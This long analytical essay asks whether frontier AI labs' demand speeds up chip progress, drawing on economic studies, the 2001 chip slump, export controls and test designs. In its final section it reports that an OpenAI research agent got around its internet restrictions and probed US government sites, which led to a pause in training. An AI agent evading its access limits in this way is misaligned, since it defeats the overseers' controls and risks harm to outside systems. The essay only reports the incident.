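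Scherer repeated Schmookler's test on 245 manufacturing industries, starting from 15,112 patents that 443 large corporations received in 1976 and 1977. Investment accounted for only 54 per cent of the variation in the number of inventions, and an industry that invested 10 per cent more got about 7 per cent more inventions. For new materials, as opposed to machines, demand accounted for less than 20 per cent. Schmookler may, by chance, have chosen industries in which inventors were unusually sensitive to demand.

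Neither study settles what causes what, because companies also invest more when someone invents a machine worth buying. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) criticized this kind of research more broadly in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*. They reviewed studies that had found demand to be the main influence on innovation and called many of the findings invalid. Most of the studies had defined demand so loosely that it covered quite different influences. According to AcaWiki's summary of the review, some of the research dealt with how inventions spread, not how people came up with them.

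Mowery and Rosenberg accepted that innovation needs demand but denied that demand is enough. The history of extreme-ultraviolet lithography supports their view, since chipmakers wanted the technology for many years before ASML could make it reliable enough for mass production.

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn better separated cause from effect by using the baby boom, which new drugs could not have caused. They worked out how much Americans of different ages spent on each category of drug, then calculated how each market would change as the baby boomers aged. When the potential market for a category grew by 1 per cent, about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs entered it.

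That fourfold response is misleading, because actual sales also seem to rise by about 4 per cent when the potential market grows by 1 per cent. The number of new drugs therefore rose roughly in proportion to actual sales. Acemoglu and Linn also warn that the extra drugs may be less useful than the average drug.

If chip research responded in the same way, the 15 per cent net fall in demand in the first worked example would eventually cut each year's progress by 15 per cent. Price-performance would then grow about 1.33-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold.

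The timing in the drug study is harder to apply to chips. Drugs take 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, and the results suggest that companies responded to market changes 10 to 20 years ahead. Drug companies can predict that a population will age, but hardly anyone in the chip industry foresaw ChatGPT, so research on AI chips could not have anticipated the boom to the same extent.

Schmookler's work and the drug study both compare markets, so they are better evidence of which markets inventors work on than of how much they invent in total. A company that stops working on a drug for young people can move its chemists to one for the middle-aged. If AI customers left, some of Nvidia's engineers could similarly go back to gaming cards. The whole industry might then invent as much as before while AI accelerators improved more slowly, and that slowdown would still reduce the overhang.

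### Time or experience

Another line of research compares two simple laws of falling cost. Moore's law originally described the growing number of transistors on a chip, but economists use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost = a × e^(−mt)

Here t is time, m is the rate of decline and a is the cost at the start. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed a different pattern. Costs fell by a constant percentage whenever the total number of aircraft ever built doubled:

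cost = b × x^(−w)

In Wright's law, x is cumulative output, b is the cost of the first unit and w measures how strongly experience lowers cost. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 per cent.

A pause that lowered chip sales would slow the fall in costs if Wright's law is true, but not if Moore's law is literally true, because costs would then keep falling at the same rate however many chips anyone buys.

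Unfortunately, past data can hardly tell them apart. Suppose cumulative output has grown exponentially, so that x = c × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

cost = b × c^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

This is Moore's law again, with m equal to w × g. The same record of falling costs will therefore fit both laws.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the laws on 62 technologies, including transistors and computer memory. They fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the following years and measured the errors. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, because output had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws' forecast errors are highly correlated.

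A formula that combined time and experience fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from their comparison. Their data included very few large falls in annual output, so the laws' similar forecasting record is weak evidence of what would happen if AI chip sales fell.

Suppose, as an invented example, that output of a chip has doubled every year and its cost has fallen by 20 per cent a year. A law based on time and a law based on experience both fit this history perfectly, but they give different forecasts once output stops doubling. The middle column assumes that time and experience each contributed half of the past decline in cost.

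| Annual output over the next three years | Fall in cost, Moore's law | Fall in cost, half from each | Fall in cost, Wright's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Stays flat | 49% | 38% | 26% |
| Halves, then stays flat | 49% | 35% | 16% |

Even under Wright's law, costs keep falling when sales collapse, because every new chip adds to experience.

### Evidence from wartime factories

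To separate the effect of time on costs from the effect of production experience, economists need an industry whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces bought what they needed for battle, largely regardless of price, and cut orders when the need passed.

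Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Production had dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the hours of work needed for each vehicle kept falling. Wright's law predicts this, because experience keeps accumulating after production slows. Moore's law would also predict a decline, so one vehicle isn't enough to tell which law is right.

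Lafond and colleagues therefore combined many products in three datasets. The first contained 152 monthly records of the labour needed to build aircraft, ships and vehicles. The second contained the unit costs of more than 500 military products, and the third contained price indices for government contracts. They estimated how fast costs fell with experience and with time alone. Time accounted for 33 per cent of the decline in the first dataset, 60 per cent in the second and 54 per cent in the third.

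I would not apply the half-and-half result directly to chips. The split varied widely between products, and in the contract data the effect of experience disappeared when each service could have its own time trend. The armed forces mostly ordered large numbers of fixed designs, whereas Nvidia replaces its designs every year or two. Lafond and colleagues also lacked monthly research figures for each product.

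The missing research figures matter most for a pause. In this study "time" covers everything that lowers costs without depending on a product's own output, including research that someone else pays for. Federal research grew very fast during the war. Chip costs could likewise seem to fall with time alone when the real cause was a growing research budget, which might depend on AI sales.

### What memory makers learned from volume

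Learning from production is especially important in chipmaking because as much as 90 per cent of a new chip's output can be faulty at first, and experience can bring that below 10 per cent (Irwin and Klenow, 1994, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*). Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, using each company's quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992. Each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by about 20 per cent. A company learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a competitor making one.

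Very little of this learning passed to the next generation of memory. Irwin and Klenow found a marginally significant carryover in only two of the seven generations. If the same is true of HBM or accelerators, a pause would slow the fall in the cost of chips already in production but barely change the starting cost of their successors.

A later study of the same industry, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for companies making several products at once. It also found that most learning comes early in a chip's life. A pause that began just as a new memory chip entered production would therefore slow the fall in its cost more than one that began two years later. Frontier labs are often among the first buyers of a new accelerator, so their orders may help pay for the expensive early period.

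Both studies cover memory chips, and the first study's data end in 1992, but they are still direct evidence about chips. They suggest that production experience cannot account for decades of improvement across generations, and much of that improvement must come from research.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip research has become much less productive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The industry's research productivity has fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017).

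In Bloom and colleagues' framework, the growth rate of transistor density is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. The industry kept up its pace because it added researchers about as fast as their productivity fell. If research budgets stopped growing, the growth rate would fall by 6.8 per cent a year.

The slowdown would be small at first. With a flat research effort, density would grow about 2.6-fold in three years, compared with 2.8-fold at the historical rate of one doubling every two years. Over ten years, it would grow about 12-fold instead of 32-fold.

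On these figures, each doubling has needed roughly 15 per cent more research than the one before. The earlier illustration, in which each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, therefore greatly overstates how quickly research has become harder. The LessWrong commenter who expected efficiency gains to fall to nearly zero when spending levelled off would need to explain why research had suddenly become much harder.

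A cut would have a larger effect than a freeze. If companies also dismissed a fifth of their researchers on the first day, density would grow only 2.1-fold in three years. The real effect over that period would probably be smaller, partly because companies would cut their least promising projects first, and partly because the chips sold during a short pause would come from research done before it.

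These figures cannot prove the framework's assumption that progress is proportional to research effort, but they do refute the idea that chips improve at a fixed rate regardless of spending. Chips kept improving at the old pace while research effort grew enormously, and nobody has shown that the pace would have continued without that increase.

### The crash of 2001

Demand for chips fell sharply when the technology boom of the late 1990s ended. Sales in 2000 were $204 billion, according to industry statistics. In June 2001 the Semiconductor Industry Association expected them to fall by 14 per cent that year and then grow to $283 billion by 2004, according to The Register's *Chip sales to fall 14% in 2001* (2001). Sales in 2001 were $139 billion, 32 per cent lower than in 2000, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*. The research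 company Gartner, which counted sales differently, calculated a fall of 33 per cent and called it the sharpest decline in the industry's history (CIOL, *Global chip sales dropped 33% in 2001*).

Investment fell further than sales. Companies bought $28.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2001, 41 per cent less than the $47.7 billion they bought in 2000, according to Semiconductor Digest (2002).

Research spending held up much better than capital spending, at least at Intel, then the largest chip company. Intel's revenue fell by about a fifth in 2001, but it spent $3.8 billion on research and development, almost the same as in 2000. Its research spending then rose every year, to about $4.8 billion in 2004, while its capital spending roughly halved between 2001 and 2003.

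Chipmakers also kept introducing new process nodes. Intel began selling processors made on its 130-nanometre process in 2001 and on its 90-nanometre process in early 2004. The gap was a little longer than the usual two years, but engineers had trouble with current leaking through such small transistors, so the delay may not have been due to lost revenue.

This is the best historical evidence that progress in chip technology can survive a sudden loss of demand lasting two or three years. It is weaker evidence about a longer slump. In mid-2001 the industry association still expected sales to grow by a fifth the next year, and a company that expects such a quick recovery has good reason to protect its research. Intel was also unusually rich. Many weaker chipmakers stopped developing their own leading-edge processes over the following decade, although the rising cost of each node would have made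 some of them stop anyway.

Space Daily's *First drop in semiconductor sales since 2001* (2009) reports sales of $255.6 billion in 2007, still below the level forecast for 2004, even after six years without another annual fall. The industry kept introducing new nodes throughout, which suggests that it can do so on a regular schedule with much less revenue than it had planned for. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how much of the extra money the industry would have spent on research.

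### Research budgets in the AI boom

The AI boom tests the opposite case, a sudden increase in demand. The figures in the table are approximate and in billions of dollars. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its row for 2024 covers the year to January 2025.

| Year | Nvidia revenue | Nvidia R&D | TSMC revenue | TSMC R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 56.8 | 4.5 |
| 2022 | 27.0 | 7.3 | 75.9 | 5.5 |
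| 2023 | 60.9 | 8.7 | 69.3 | 5.9 |
| 2024 | 130.5 | 12.9 | 90.1 | 6.4 |

Between 2021 and 2024, research spending at Nvidia and TSMC rose more slowly than revenue. Each 1 per cent increase in revenue came with an increase in research spending of about 0.6 per cent at Nvidia and 0.8 per cent at TSMC. Nvidia's revenue almost quintupled, while its research budget grew about 2.4-fold.

The yearly figures fit less well with the idea that research spending rises and falls with revenue. Nvidia raised its research spending by well over a third in 2022, when its revenue hardly changed, and TSMC raised its own in 2023 while its revenue fell. Both companies seem to plan research around the sales they expect several years ahead. That agrees with the demand model, but it also means that a brief fall in orders might not reduce research.

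Growth in spending also overstates growth in research. Nvidia pays its engineers partly in shares, so the same team can cost more when the share price rises. Its budget covers software and networking as well as processors. If the whole industry competes for a limited number of experienced chip designers, part of any extra money will go to raising their pay.

### Where the extra speed came from

Nvidia released new data-centre chip designs in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024. In 2023 it responded quickly to demand by adopting a plan to release new AI chips every year, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. For example, the 2025 chip, Blackwell Ultra, used the same manufacturing process as the 2024 Blackwell, and its gains came mainly from more memory and faster low-precision arithmetic.

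Comparing the chips' advertised speeds is more revealing. The A100 came out in 2020, the H100 in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. The table uses the fastest version of Blackwell and splits each increase in peak speed into its main parts.

| Part of the increase | A100 to H100 | H100 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Total increase at each chip's lowest floating-point precision | 6.3× | 5× |
| From halving the number of bits | 2× | 2× |
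| From using more processor silicon | none | 2× |
| What remains | 3.2× | 1.25× |

Low-precision arithmetic represents each number with fewer bits, which lets a chip do more calculations per second but makes them less exact. Nvidia's data-centre chips gained 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100 and a 4-bit version with Blackwell. The extra speed is useful when a model still works well at lower precision, as many do when serving customers. Chips cannot keep getting faster this way for long, because two more halvings would leave a single bit.

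Blackwell also joins two large processor chips in one package, which doubles the package's speed without improving either chip. With both effects removed, the gain is about 1.25-fold, compared with 3.2-fold in the previous generation. Much of the earlier gain came from moving to a newer TSMC process and using more power, whereas Blackwell uses an improved version of the H100's process. Speed per watt in 16-bit arithmetic grew about 1.8-fold in the previous generation and 1.5-fold with Blackwell.

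On this evidence, the boom has not made processors improve faster. But Blackwell is an early test, because Nvidia must have settled much of its design before AI sales took off in 2023. The full effect of the money from those sales might not appear until later generations.

Packaging has improved faster. Lithography machines can expose only a limited area at once, called a reticle, so designers who want a larger processor have to join several chips. According to 张, TSMC said in October 2026 that it was mass-producing packages five times the size of a reticle and developing versions 9 and 14 times the size. AI chips use most of the world's advanced packaging, so the labs' demand gives TSMC a strong reason to develop it. But a package with more chips needs more wafer area and often more memory, so speed per package will rise much faster than speed per dollar.

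The price-performance figures in Vladimir_Nesov's post stayed close to the long-run trend after 2022, and the second processor also accounts for most of Blackwell's gain in those figures. Nvidia could add it without greatly raising the cost of a data centre, because processor silicon is a small part of that cost.

Buyers' costs may have fallen more slowly than Nvidia's because Nvidia's profit margins rose, which would hide some of the improvement in its chips. Its gross margin rose from about 65 per cent in the year to January 2022 to about 75 per cent in the year to January 2025. At the higher margin, a product that costs the same to make sells for 1.4 times as much. Part of the rise reflects Nvidia's shift from gaming cards to more profitable data-centre chips, so the hidden improvement is probably smaller than this 1.4-fold difference.

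### Did AI demand bring the next node forward?

A JPMorgan report gives three reasons to expect TSMC's capacity to grow faster, one of which is an earlier schedule for A14, the company's next major node after N2 (聯合新聞網). If AI customers had persuaded TSMC to finish a node sooner, that would be good evidence that process technology responds to demand.

In October 2026, however, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei said that A14 was going according to plan, with trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028 (张), the same production date TSMC gave when it announced A14 in 2025. JPMorgan may be comparing the schedule with its own earlier forecast, or it may mean that TSMC will build A14 capacity sooner, but neither would show that the technology itself is arriving early.

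New TSMC nodes have not arrived faster either. TSMC began volume production of N7 in 2018, N5 in 2020, N3 at the end of 2022 and N2 at the end of 2025. The gaps between nodes grew from about two years to about three while AI revenue rose sharply. If A14 production starts in 2028, the gap will at best return to a little over two years.

Demand is clearly affecting how much capacity TSMC builds for each node. More customers are taking part in A14's development than took part in N2's at the same stage, and 张 reports that Wei expects A14 to become the larger node. N2's annual capacity should more than double in 2027. TSMC can make both of these capacity changes without advancing the technology.

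TSMC plans to start using the latest lithography machines, known as High-NA EUV, in 2030, later than some competitors. These machines print finer patterns than its present ones. Wei explained that by then the technology would be mature and cheap enough for mass production. TSMC has plenty of money and customers, so its decision to wait suggests that engineering and cost limit its use of these machines more than a lack of demand does.

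But the absence of an effect so far is weak evidence that there will never be one. TSMC takes five to seven years to develop a node and bring it to volume production, so work on a node arriving in 2028 began between 2021 and 2023. A node started after the boom was under way, say in 2024, would reach volume production between 2029 and 2031. Until then, we can use TSMC's record to check whether AI demand speeds up a node already in development, but not whether it leads to better nodes later.

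### How quickly each layer responds

The evidence supports different answers for different parts of chip technology. The delays in the table are judgements based on development times and past behaviour, not measurements.

| Layer | Response to a lasting change in demand | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Yield and cost of chips already in production | Clear, and strongest early in a chip's life | Months to two years |
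| Accelerator design and advanced packaging | Probably substantial, since AI customers pay for most of it | One to four years |
| Process nodes | Possible, but not yet visible in schedules | Five to seven years |
| New kinds of lithography | Very uncertain | Perhaps a decade or more |

HBM probably belongs with accelerator design and packaging, because almost all of its buyers make AI chips. Its makers have a reason to keep developing it during a short pause, since a company that stopped could lose orders for the next generation to one of its two competitors. If all three expected the market to shrink for ten years, they would have much less reason to continue.

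The delays may differ when demand falls. A company can start a packaging project within months of a new order, but it will often finish one it has largely paid for, even after losing the customer. Intel's behaviour after 2001 fits this pattern. Recovery could also be slow, because a company that breaks up a research team can't restore the team's experience just by raising the budget.

I expect a three-year pause would have little effect on process nodes and would modestly slow accelerators and packaging, mostly in its last year or two. A ten-year pause could slow every layer if the industry believed it would last, with most of the slowdown in nodes coming in the second half of the decade. The size of that slowdown would depend on phone makers and other chip buyers, who would be paying for a larger share of the research.

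## How to test the model

Frontier labs' spending on computing and the chip industry's output of AI chips have both risen every year since late 2022. To test the demand model, researchers have to work out how much of the growth in output the labs' spending caused.

### Why spending and output rise together

Cheaper chips raise the labs' demand. When a dollar buys more computing, a lab can afford a larger training run and charge its customers less. In a shortage the link is more direct, because a lab uses whatever chips it can get. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several labs feared they had spent too little on computing, and that OpenAI had closed its video generator, Sora, to free chips for other work. When labs are this short of chips, extra chip output causes extra lab spending, which is the reverse of the demand model's claim.

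Chip companies help finance some of the labs' demand. Nvidia has given $105 billion of credit support to a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If OpenAI fills that campus with Nvidia chips, its demand will partly result from Nvidia's own decision to support it.

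Optimism about AI can also raise both frontier labs' demand for hardware and investment in producing it. An investor who expects AI to be very profitable might put money into both OpenAI and SK Hynix, and both companies would expand even if neither affected the other.

The order of events doesn't show whether demand from frontier labs drives hardware progress, because chip companies invest before orders arrive. By late October 2026, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, including $118 billion due after January 2028. If factories expand a year before the labs' spending jumps, they may still have expanded because their owners expected the jump.

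A small model shows how misleading the joint rise can be:

H = βL + γO

L = δH + θO

Here H is the percentage growth in hardware, L is the growth in the labs' spending and O is the rise in optimism. The demand model is a claim about β, the effect of the labs' spending on hardware. Suppose that β is zero, γ and θ are 1, and δ is 0.5. If optimism rises by 10 per cent, hardware grows by 10 per cent and the labs' spending by 15 per cent. A researcher who compared the two would find about 0.67 per cent more hardware for every 1 per cent of extra lab spending, even though the spending caused none of the growth in hardware.

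### Comparing exposed and unexposed hardware

A better approach is to compare kinds of hardware that depend on AI to different degrees. If AI demand drives progress, HBM should have pulled away from ordinary memory after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, data-centre GPUs from gaming GPUs, and advanced nodes from older ones. A regression, which estimates how strongly one quantity varies with others, can combine these pairs:

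ln(Y_it) = a_i + b_t + β(E_i × P_t) + cX_it + u_it

- Y_it is the outcome for hardware type i in quarter t. It could be units shipped, factory capacity or speed per dollar, with a separate regression for each.
- a_i is a constant for each type, which removes lasting differences between, say, memory and processors.
- b_t is a constant for each quarter, which removes anything that affects every type equally, such as a recession.
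- E_i is the type's exposure, the share of its sales that goes to AI, from 0 to 1.
- P_t is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards.
- X_it stands for other influences, such as phone and PC sales, and c is their effect.
- u_it is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

β measures how much further a fully exposed type of hardware has moved than an unexposed one. If β is 0.5, a type with an exposure of 0.9 ends up about 49 per cent ahead of a type with an exposure of 0.1, compared with where the two would otherwise have stood (e^(0.5 × 0.8) = 1.49).

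To get the elasticity e from β, researchers would also need to estimate how much demand rose. They would run the same regression with expected sales as the outcome, then divide β by the new coefficient. If full exposure raised the logarithm of speed per dollar by 0.5 and the logarithm of expected sales by 1.0, e would be 0.5. This estimate would cover demand from all AI customers, including Meta's demand for chips to run its recommender systems, so it would apply to the frontier labs only if chip companies respond to their demand as they do to everyone else's.

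Researchers should also determine each hardware type's exposure to AI demand from data collected before the boom, or from the parts that an AI server needs, because the share of a product's sales that now goes to AI is partly a result of the boom they want to study.

Late 2022 is an awkward starting point because the slump in phones, PCs and memory and the loss of cryptocurrency miners as customers hurt the comparison products at about the time P_t changes from 0 to 1. The estimated effect of AI would therefore include gaps caused by the slump. Estimating a separate β for each quarter would help distinguish the two. A gap that opened before ChatGPT would suggest a cause other than AI demand, and one that closed when PC sales recovered would point to the slump.

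Three pairs are also very few. If AI had no effect and either member of each pair was equally likely to grow faster, the AI product would grow faster in all three pairs one time in eight.

### When the comparison group shares a factory

The most serious problem is that AI also affects the products in the comparison group. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) analyses this problem for policies whose effects spill over into neighbouring areas, so that those areas no longer show what would have happened without the policy. In the chip industry, the equivalent of a neighbouring area is a product that shares a factory, a supplier or a team of engineers with AI hardware.

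Suppose that without the boom, memory makers would have expanded the factory space for HBM and for ordinary memory from 100 units each to 120. With the boom, they expand the space for HBM to 200 units and cut the space for ordinary memory to 90 to make room. The boom has raised HBM space by 67 per cent (200 units instead of 120), but using ordinary memory as the baseline would put the effect at 122 per cent (200 against 90). The boom has raised total space by only 21 per cent (290 units instead of 240).

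Shared research causes the opposite error, an underestimate. Suppose that without the boom, all GPUs would have become 1.2 times as fast per dollar. With it, data-centre GPUs become 2 times as fast per dollar, and gaming GPUs 1.4 times because they borrow some of the new designs. The true effect on data-centre GPUs is again 67 per cent, but comparing them with gaming GPUs gives 43 per cent. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that estimates are also biased towards zero when untreated people share in a treatment's benefit, though in general spillovers can bias estimates in either direction.

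| More exposed | Comparison | What they share | Likely error in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Ordinary memory | Factory space | Too high for output |
| Data-centre GPUs | Gaming GPUs | Designs, engineers, wafers and memory | Too low for technology, too high for output |
| Advanced nodes | Older nodes | Convertible tools and some customers | Could go either way |

Gaming GPUs may hardly count as a comparison group any more. Nvidia's graphics segment grew by 62 per cent in the year to October 2026, compared with 108 per cent for its computing and networking segment. Some of the growth in graphics probably came from AI, since companies buy professional graphics cards to run models. TSMC shares capacity between its N7, N5 and N3 nodes, so one of them can't be used as a comparison for another.

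Researchers could keep only the uncontaminated products, such as car chips made on lines too old for any AI processor. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) calls these pure donors, but warns that most or all candidates may be contaminated and that the ones researchers have to drop may be the most useful. Ordinary memory, for example, would have to be dropped even though it resembles HBM far more than a car chip does. *Three's a crowd* (2026) explains that subtracting a further comparison from a place without the policy doesn't remove the problem either. No large chip market escaped the AI boom, so none could provide that comparison anyway.

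Another option is to compare each product with a forecast from before the boom, which *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) discusses as an alternative to a comparison group. This avoids contamination but depends on the forecast. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that it didn't expect its 2026 sales to fall below 2025's. A year later, it expected 2026 sales to rise by about 36 per cent, to €44–45 billion. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* gives the company's sales range for 2030 as €44–60 billion, so ASML is on course to reach the bottom of that range four years early.

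Higher prices explain little of this, because ASML's new prices take effect from 2027, and the company plans to make about 65 of its standard extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2026, up from 44 shipped in 2025. This is strong evidence that tool output responds to unexpected demand within about a year. It can't separate the frontier labs' demand from other demand, because the foundries and memory makers that bought these tools also make chips for phones, PCs and AI users outside the labs.

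For these reasons the regression is better for ruling out extreme answers than for measuring e. If it showed that HBM and packaging had advanced no faster than products outside the boom, even with the errors that favour AI, the demand model would be hard to defend.

### Using shocks to expected demand

An event study looks at what companies did after unexpected news. The news should change the demand that chip companies expect without directly changing what they can make. Researchers record the companies' plans just before it, then see how the companies revise those plans for the same future year:

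e ≈ (percentage change in the plan) ÷ (percentage change in expected demand)

If news cuts expected demand for 2028 by 10 per cent and a foundry cuts its 2028 capex plan by 8 per cent, e is 0.8. The foundry will publish its new plan, but researchers have to estimate the change in expected demand from contracts and analysts' forecasts. They should also compare more exposed companies with less exposed ones, and check for other news on the same days.

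Plans are a better outcome to measure than share prices, which mostly reflect expected profits and can move on news unrelated to factories. Shares in AI infrastructure companies fell sharply on the first trading day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. A week later, enthusiasm for Meta's AI assistant had drawn investors back, according to *KI-Euphorie bekommt Dämpfer* (Stephan and Kurschat, 2026).

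The fall in chip shares on 8 October, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, is even less useful as a test. *OpenAI被曝年化收入不及预期* (郑, 2026) describes ties to OpenAI for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom but none for Intel, yet Intel's shares fell further than any of theirs. TSMC's shares fell 3 per cent that day, but the company raised its sales forecast a week later.

Four kinds of decision are closer to what the demand model is about:

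- Capex guidance is public and easy to compare, but guidance for the current year hardly reflects recent news. The plan for the next year or the one after is more useful.
- Tool orders show intentions years ahead. Researchers need to know whether a customer cancelled a machine or only let another company have its place in the queue.
- R&D budgets are the link between sales and better chips, though companies rarely publish them by product.
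- Release dates measure progress itself. They respond so slowly that a chip launched within a year of the news says almost nothing.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tests. DeepSeek had already said that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost less than $6 million in chip rental, not counting earlier research. Investors feared that labs would need far fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its market value, almost $600 billion.

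Chip companies and their customers kept investing after R1 came out. TSMC had published its 2025 capex plan on 16 January, days before the release, and it spent slightly more than the midpoint of its planned range that year. In April, Meta raised its 2025 capex plan from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion.

This is good evidence that share prices are a bad guide to investment. It is a much weaker test of the demand model, because nobody knew whether DeepSeek's methods would lower demand for chips or raise it. If an AI model needs a tenth of the computing but people use it ten times as much, demand for chips stays the same. A cautious planner at TSMC who followed expected demand could therefore have had no reason to change the plan.

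### The loss of Chinese customers

Export controls are a stronger shock, because a government removed customers who still wanted to buy. China brought in about 13 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to satisfy earlier rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. By November 2026 the company was assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China in its outlook, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*.

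Nvidia's revenue still more than doubled over the year to October 2026, and Nvidia says its product plans are on track. Its other customers had more than replaced the lost Chinese sales, as HBM buyers had done on a smaller scale in early 2025. Because total demand never fell, the episode is evidence about r, the replacement of lost demand, but not about how Nvidia's research would respond to a real fall. The frontier labs were also among the customers who replaced the lost sales.

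ASML is a similar case further up the supply chain. In October 2025 it expected demand from its Chinese customers to be "significantly lower" in 2026, reducing sales of its older deep-ultraviolet machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, it now plans to make about as many of the main type of these machines as last year. ASML still gets about a fifth of its revenue from China, and its sales of tools to memory makers should rise by about 75 per cent in 2026. Other buyers can evidently take over a toolmaker's capacity when their own industry is booming.

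Inside China, the controls had the opposite effect, because they gave local chip designers a market that Nvidia had dominated. Cambricon, which designs AI accelerators, took in more than 40 times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. The demand model predicts this kind of expansion, followed by more research and better chips. But the United States also restricted the tools and HBM that Chinese manufacturers can buy, and the Chinese government subsidizes the industry. The restrictions could slow the improvement of Chinese chips and the subsidies could speed it up, which makes the effect of demand hard to isolate.

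A partial reopening would be a cleaner test. In late September 2026 The Information reported that Chinese authorities might let companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy a new Nvidia chip. dpa-AFX's *Tech-Werte unter Druck* mentions a fear that this would weaken China's own AI hardware development. The decision would change demand for Chinese accelerators but leave the ban on advanced tools in place. If the demand model is right, Cambricon and its larger rival Huawei should then order fewer wafers, and their later chips should arrive late or improve less. A critic would expect the chips to continue on schedule, but state support could also keep them on schedule even if progress at ordinary companies does depend on sales.

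### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The closest thing to a direct test was OpenAI's two pauses in training its most capable models. The first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. In August OpenAI announced it had halted some training for two weeks, while smaller runs and customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also stopped its research clusters from running frontier models that could execute code or reach the internet, then cleared each type of work separately. It said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company kept a larger run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

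The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models after a research agent got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would resume once it had better safeguards and that it expected to pause again in future (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It restarted training on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

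The public had no sign that the pause had ended when TSMC held its call on 15 October. TSMC still kept its capital spending plan and raised its sales forecast, and ASML and Nvidia reported no pullback either.

| Plan or forecast | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 2026 capex | $60–64 billion (July) | $60–64 billion (October) |
| TSMC's 2026 sales growth | Slightly above 40% (July) | About 44% (October) |
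| ASML's 2026 sales | €43–45 billion (July) | €44–45 billion (October) |
| Nvidia's supply commitments | $279 billion (late July) | $390 billion (late October) |
| Nvidia's sales growth in the year to January 2028 | About 70% | About 75% (November) |

The July sales figure comes from ASML (2026). ASML's capacity plans are more informative, because they concern later years. The company already planned to raise capacity for its main machines by 30 per cent in 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent in 2028. In October it said that even this wouldn't satisfy its customers and it was looking for ways to add more. Some customers wanted to reserve machines for 2029 and 2030.

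TSMC's figures for 2026 could hardly have changed, because three-quarters of the year had passed and it had started many of the wafers behind its fourth-quarter sales during the summer. It declined to give a capex figure for 2027, though 张 reports that it expected to spend significantly more over 2026 to 2028 than over the previous three years. Its decision to build another N3 factory for 2028 is better evidence, since it could have postponed the factory. Nvidia's larger commitments are mostly long-term contracts for memory, so part of the increase may reflect fear of shortages and higher prices.

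By a rough calculation, these pauses could have reduced demand for chips only slightly. OpenAI accounted for about 13 per cent of the growth in the world's AI computing in 2025 and used about half of its computing for research and training. The two main halts lasted about 24 days in total, or 6.6 per cent of a year. Even if OpenAI had cut its orders in proportion and nobody had bought the chips it gave up, annual demand would have fallen by 0.13 × 0.5 × 0.066, or about 0.4 per cent, which is much smaller than the spread of more than 6 per cent in TSMC's capex range for the year.

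OpenAI also had good reasons not to cut its orders. It was still serving customers, it was short of computing power, and companies don't give up multi-year data centre leases because their research stops for ten days.

The pauses could have had a larger effect by making longer ones seem more likely. Suppose they raised the chance of a long halt at all five labs from 5 per cent to 10, and that such a halt would remove 22 per cent of AI chip purchases. Expected purchases would then fall by 1.1 per cent, still too little to detect when the industry's forecasts were rising by several points a quarter.

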